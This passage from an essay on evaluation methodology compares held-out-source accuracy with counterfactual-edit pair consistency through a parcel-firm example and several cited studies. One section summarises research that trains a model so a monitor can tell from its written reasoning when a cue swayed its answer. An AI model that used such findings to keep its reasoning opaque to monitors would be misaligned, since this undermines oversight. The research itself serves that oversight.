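Zhou and colleagues' misleading rate and Xu and colleagues' retention measure count only the items that a model got right before the edit, so each model is scored on its own set of items. This can reverse the ranking of two models.

Suppose the firm edits the dates in 1,000 notes and tests two models. Model A gets 900 of the originals right, including all 600 that model B gets right:

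| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Originals right | 900 | 600 |
| Old answer kept after the edit | 180 | 60 |
| Share kept, among the model's own right answers | 20% | 10% |
| Share kept, among the 600 that both got right | 8% | 10% |
| Pair consistency, all 1,000 notes | 72% | 54% |

Model A ignores the new date slightly less often than B on the 600 notes that both models got right. It seems twice as likely to ignore the date overall because it also answered 300 harder notes correctly and kept the old answer on 132 of them. The firm should compare the models on the notes that both got right and also report pair consistency over all the notes.

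Comparing a single-item score with a pair score can also mislead when the two cover different items. *Back to Square One* (2021) tested a model on Winogrande, a set of sentences in which the model has to work out who or what a word refers to. Many of the sentences have a twin with a small change that reverses the answer. The model got 78.3% of all the sentences right, but it got both sentences right in only 58.45% of the pairs. On the sentences that have a twin, it got 71.49% right. So about 7 points of the 20-point gap come from leaving out the sentences without twins, which seem to be easier, and about 13 come from requiring both answers to be right.

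Missing answers can have the same effect. When Cichoń and Dmitruk limited outputs to 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of its responses. They counted missing verdicts as a separate outcome. Dropping those responses would have meant scoring GPT-5.2 on a different set of pairs from the other models.

### Why shortcut benchmarks rank methods differently

An average over several benchmarks can mix different measurements, even if each benchmark scores every method on the same items. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared 22 training methods on benchmarks meant to show how well a method keeps models from relying on shortcuts. The benchmarks score each method by its accuracy on the group of items where it does worst, which on Waterbirds could be water birds photographed on land.

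The method that did best on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. A developer who averaged the two might choose a method that suits neither purpose. Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a valid shortcut benchmark:

- Ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- The scores must differ between methods.
- The benchmark must agree most with other benchmarks where the shortcut causes similar difficulty.

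To apply the last condition, they train one model in the ordinary way and another with more weight on small groups, which discourages it from using the shortcut. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst group:

K = log (probability under the reweighted model / probability under the ordinary model)

A high K means the shortcut makes the task much harder. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which suggests that shortcuts aren't the main difficulty in NICO++. The two benchmarks therefore seem to measure different things, even though researchers use both to compare the same methods. ImageNetBG, a benchmark with altered image backgrounds, failed all three conditions. MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, met the first two but not the third. Bell and colleagues point out that MNLI's creators never intended it as a test of shortcuts.

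They advise developers to calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. On five of eight datasets, this did at least as well as choosing the method with the best average, whether over all benchmarks or only the valid ones. It beat the choice based on all benchmarks by at most about 2 points, and on one dataset it did nearly 4 points worse. Following the advice also requires labels for the shortcut, which a firm may not have.

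*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) suggests one reason for such disagreements. Methods for reducing shortcuts improved most on a test set that reversed the shortcut, by between 3% and about 10%. How much a method seems to help therefore depends on both the method and what the test set does to the shortcut.

Benchmarks for language models disagree too. *BenchBrowser* (2026) gathered sets of test items relevant to the same skill and found that some sets ranked models in conflicting orders. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did.

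They also found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a common test of social bias, agreed more with rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and its accuracy on the item can't show which.

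## Choosing which result to report

Before choosing a test, a benchmark's designers should write down the sentence they want to publish. The parcel firm might want to make any of these claims about its model:

| Claim | Test that can support it |
|---|---|
| "It will work on text from elsewhere." | Accuracy on several held-out sources |
| "Its answers rest on the dates." | Answer-changing edits to the dates |
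| "It ignores apologies." | Answer-preserving edits that delete apologies, compared with a paraphrase baseline |
| "It uses the dates wherever the text comes from." | Answer-changing edits to the dates in texts from held-out sources |

Designers go wrong when they run a test first and then choose whichever claim sounds best. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the same mistake in the evaluation of deployed AI systems, where evaluators treat observations made for one purpose as evidence for a different claim.

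*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the claim. It quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In the paper's example, a system's accuracy on mathematics olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

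Many benchmark papers leave out this step. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. (Reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.)

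In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the thing to be measured had several parts, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately. "Robustness", for example, could mean any of the firm's four claims. Bean and colleagues also consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity where its results are taken as evidence of logical reasoning. The parcel firm would similarly claim more than it measured if it tested accuracy on emails and wrote that its model understands lateness.

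### A worked example of each claim

**"It will work on text from elsewhere."** The firm tests its model on eight held-out sources. Accuracy averages 86%, with a standard deviation of 8 points between sources. The 95% interval for the average over similar sources is 79% to 93%. But a depot that installs the model has only one new source, and accuracy there could plausibly be as low as 66%. The firm should report this lower figure as well as the average.

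**"Its answers rest on the dates."** The firm changes the arrival date in 500 office notes to reverse the correct answer. Pair consistency is 88%, while guessing would give at most 25%. When the firm restores the arrival dates and changes the promised dates instead, pair consistency is only 61%. The firm can say that the answers usually follow the arrival date, but saying that they rest on "the dates" would claim too much.

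*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) shows why a claim about counterfactual edits should name the kind of edit tested. Its model kept its answer after 92.21% of paraphrases and mostly updated its answer to match changes in the evidence, but it had trouble with edits to a statement's scope. For example, when given the statement that not all six sensors had passed a test, it inferred that some had, although the statement would also be true if none had.

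**"It ignores apologies."** To test this claim, the firm deletes the apology from 1,000 notes, and the model's answer changes on 52 of them. Matched paraphrases change 48 answers. The answer changes only after the deletion on 30 notes and only after the paraphrase on 26, so the difference is 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 1.9. The firm can say that deleting an apology changes the answer on at most about 2 more notes in 100 than rewording does, but this doesn't prove that apologies have no effect.

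To test the claim "It uses the dates wherever the text comes from," the firm edits the arrival date in 125 texts from each of the eight held-out sources. Pair consistency averages 79%, with a standard error of about 3 points, and ranges from 60% on call transcripts to 91% on drivers' messages. The standard error would have been 8 or 9 points if the firm had made all 1,000 edits in a single new source. The firm also has to say which texts it could edit. If a quarter of the emails give no arrival date, the result doesn't cover them.

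### When accuracy on new sources is enough

A firm that only wants its emails sorted might not care how the model does it. Salaudeen and colleagues make a good argument for this view in *Measurement to Meaning*. If olympiad scores reliably predict scores on college linear algebra, people can use them for that purpose, even if nobody agrees on what ability they measure. Similarly, a model that looks for the word "refund" is useful if it classifies 90% of emails correctly. Counterfactual edits also take skilled work, are sometimes faulty, and can produce texts that no customer would write.

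I think this argument works if the firm claims only that the model is accurate on sources like those it tested, while those sources stay the same. But suppose the firm adds a footer to every email saying "See our refund policy". The model now answers "late" every time, so its accuracy falls to 50% if half the emails are about late parcels, even though customers describe their deliveries as before. No test on last year's emails would have predicted the drop, but editing the dates would have shown that the model never used them.

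The firm could compare real texts instead of artificial ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises random word insertions and unconstrained edits by language models because they often produce text unlike natural data. It instead matches each question in a real dataset with others that differ from it in only a few features. These comparisons are more realistic, but several features can change at once. Two real emails with different dates will probably also differ in tone and length, so the firm couldn't attribute a change of answer to the date.

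Asking the model to cite its evidence doesn't measure the same thing as editing, though it would take less work. One control in Geng's speech benchmark scored 0.857 for citing the right evidence, yet it never cited the decisive cue and made none of the changes that the edits required.

### When edits are enough

The first argument for reporting only edits is that held-out sources can't expose a shortcut that works in every source. Adding a ninth or tenth source won't expose the refund reader if people use the word the same way in all of them. The audit by Salaudeen and colleagues suggests that most new-domain benchmarks have this weakness. Stanford HAI reports that the same researchers found shortcuts to be a concern outside images too, in Civil Comments, a collection of about 2 million comments from news sites.

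Counterfactual edits also help to locate a fault. A fall in accuracy from 92% to 78% could have many causes, but if pair consistency is 88% for arrival dates and 61% for promised dates, the firm knows to work on promised dates.

But the edit results cover only the sources the firm edited, as the office-format reader shows. Edits are enough if the firm will use the model only on office notes, or if it wants to know how one factor, such as a customer's name, affects answers on texts it already has. The audit is a reason to choose new sources more carefully, as Salaudeen and colleagues recommend, rather than to stop testing on them.

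### Why two separate results may not be enough

The best reason to report both results is that they can favour different models. In the distillation study by Xu and colleagues, the standard method scored 52.4% on original papers and 39.2% on edited ones. An alternative that measured the gap between student and teacher differently scored 48.9% and 45.7%. A developer would choose the standard method if they saw only the scores on original papers, but the alternative if they saw only the scores on edited ones. With both, the developer can also see that the alternative hardly improved on the student before distillation.

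High accuracy on emails and high pair consistency on notes together don't show that the model uses the dates everywhere. Suppose a model compares dates in the form "5 March" and looks for the word "refund" when it finds no dates in that form. It could have a pair consistency of 100% on notes and an accuracy of 90% on emails without ever using a date in an email.

### Crossing edits with sources

To catch that model, the firm has to edit texts in both sources. In a *crossed design*, it tests original and edited items from a familiar source and from a new one, then reports accuracy on the originals and pair consistency for each source. Here are the results for the four invented readers and for this fifth model, called the fallback reader:

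| | Accuracy, notes | Pair consistency, notes | Accuracy, emails | Pair consistency, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date reader | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refund reader | 90% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Office-format reader | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Code reader | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Fallback reader | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0% |

No two rows are the same. The change in pair consistency from notes to emails measures whether dependence on the dates transfers. Pair consistency falls by 100 points for the office-format reader and the fallback reader, which use the dates only in notes. It doesn't change for the date reader, which uses them in both sources, or the refund reader, which uses them in neither. The firm therefore needs to report the levels as well as the change to distinguish the date reader from the refund reader.

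Real models will have less extreme scores. Suppose the firm's model has 93% accuracy and 88% pair consistency on notes, but averages 86% accuracy and 79% pair consistency on the eight held-out sources, a 9-point drop in pair consistency. On notes, the model classifies the edited version correctly for 88/93, or 94.6%, of the originals it classified correctly. At that rate, its pair consistency on the held-out sources would be 0.946 × 86 = 81.4%. Lower accuracy on the original texts therefore accounts for nearly 7 of the 9 points, and a higher error rate on the edited versions of correctly classified originals accounts for the other 2 or so.

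That calculation shows where the errors are, but not why the model made them. It may have misread the dates in the original texts or relied on something else. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), a benchmark that edits images to contradict what models expect, also reports accuracy on the originals to help explain failures on the edited versions. Accuracy was generally higher on the originals, which suggests that many of the failures weren't simply due to poor recognition or unanswerable questions. But for one group of medical images, accuracy was lower even on the originals, so failures on the edited versions are harder to interpret.

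A difference between sources may also come from the edits. Zhou and colleagues made the same kind of edit in three question-answering datasets. Under the strict instruction, with the answer at the end of the passage, the average misleading rate was 41.3% on HotpotQA, 37.0% on TriviaQA and 35.0% on SearchQA. The datasets also differ in style, difficulty and which questions each model could answer beforehand, so Zhou and colleagues don't conclude that questions combining several facts make models easier to mislead. The firm should use the same size of date change and the same share of late parcels in every source. It should also check that people can follow the edited emails as easily as the edited notes.

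### Could one number do the job?

A benchmark could report only pair consistency on the new source. A high value supports the claims about both accuracy and dependence, at least for emails the firm could edit, because the model must get both versions of an email right.

A low value is much less informative. The refund reader, the office-format reader, the code reader and the fallback reader all score 0% on emails. The office-format reader needs training on more date formats. The refund reader doesn't use dates, but it may be accurate enough to sort emails today. The code reader doesn't use dates either, and it isn't accurate enough to sort emails. A developer who saw only the zeros couldn't tell which model to retrain, which to use for now and which to discard.

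If a benchmark can report only one number and needs to support the fourth claim, pair consistency on new sources is the best choice. But the other three numbers take little extra work to report, because accuracy on the new source comes from the same test and the firm has probably already scored the familiar source.

### Edits on held-out datasets

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, measured the effects of edits on datasets they had left out of training. They studied whether the reasoning a language model writes before it answers reveals what influenced the answer. They asked the model two-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one option, and compared its answers. A second model, the monitor, read the reasoning and predicted what the answer would have been without the cue.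 Training rewarded reasoning that led the monitor to predict correctly.

Their score combines two rates. *Recall* is the share of cue-influenced answers that the monitor detects, and *specificity* is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. The score is

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

A monitor that never reports influence has a recall of 0, so its G-mean is also 0, even if cues rarely affect the answers.

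Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. They then tested it on three other datasets:

| Dataset | G-mean before training | G-mean after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (used in training) | 0.510 | 0.791 | +0.281 |
| ARC, science questions | 0.547 | 0.898 | +0.351 |
| ETHICS, everyday moral judgments | 0.358 | 0.636 | +0.278 |
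| MedQA, medical exam questions | 0.247 | 0.718 | +0.471 |

The improvement on each held-out dataset was about as large as on MMLU, or larger. Readers need the scores from before training to see this. The ETHICS score was 15.2 points below the MMLU score before training and 15.5 points below it afterward. A reader who saw only the later scores might think that the training had carried over poorly to ETHICS.

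This is good evidence that the effect of the training transfers across datasets, but it doesn't measure pair consistency. A high G-mean means that the written reasoning reveals when a cue changed the answer. The model may still follow the professor's opinion and may still answer incorrectly. The researchers also inserted the cues, so the held-out datasets supplied new questions but not cues from new authors.

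Success on new datasets didn't extend to every kind of edit. Hase and Potts found no transfer between these cues and more varied edits written by a language model. They also trained a larger model on cues that argue against an option. Its G-mean on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that argue for an option.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also varies both edits and sources. It trains models to predict the results of counterfactual experiments on language models, then tests them on new cases from the collection of prompts used in training and on transcripts from an automated testing tool. The trained models did much better than the untrained one on both. Their AUC was within 0.03 of Opus's on every set. Opus is a strong Anthropic model that had not had this training.

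### Naming the main measure in advance

A crossed design with eight new sources and three kinds of edit produces dozens of numbers, and some will look good by chance. A firm that makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one false positive.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* how easily a promising result can disappear. They compared three ways of organising an AI agent's work on 80 tasks in which it uses tools to help a simulated user. Each method had two attempts at every task. They used 40 tasks to find the best method and any types of task where its advantage weakened, then checked those findings on the other 40.

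With the language model Qwen3-8B, an agent that planned its work and checked its actions beat a simpler agent by 3.75 percentage points on the discovery tasks, a net gain of only three successes in 80 attempts. On the fresh tasks, the advantage was 0.0 points. The researchers had planned ten claims for this model and ten for another, and confirmed none of the 20.

They don't conclude that the methods are equally good, because 40 tasks are too few to detect differences large enough to matter in practice. The study didn't involve new sources or edits to evidence, but a firm that picks its best result from a crossed design runs the same risk. If the firm announces the source or edit that showed the largest improvement, it should expect a smaller improvement on new texts.

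The firm should therefore choose one main measure that matches its claim before it sees any results. If it wants to claim that the model uses the dates wherever the text comes from, the main measure could be the average pair consistency over the held-out sources, with everything else reported as secondary. Xu and colleagues do something similar in their distillation study. Their primary comparison is the difference between the effects of training on edited and original papers, and they correct the secondary results for the number of tests. If the firm notices an unexpected pattern, such as poor results on transcripts, it should check the pattern on new transcripts before making a claim about it.

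### A reporting template

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which collected recommendations from 52 studies of AI evaluation, found agreement that reporting is a weak area. A short table would prevent most of the confusion between transfer and dependence. Here is one for the firm's fourth claim:

| Entry | The firm's report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's answers follow the arrival date in texts from new sources. Main measure, chosen in advance: average pair consistency on held-out sources. |
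| What changed | The source of the text and, within each pair, the arrival date |
| What stayed fixed | The model, the rule for lateness, the share of late parcels and the rest of each text |
| Number of sources | Eight, with 125 pairs from each. Pair consistency averaged 79% and ranged from 60% to 91%. |
| Baseline | At most 25% for guessing, and 88% for the same model on office notes |
| What the score does not show | Whether the answers follow the promised date, how the model handles texts without an arrival date, or how it would do on sources unlike these eight |
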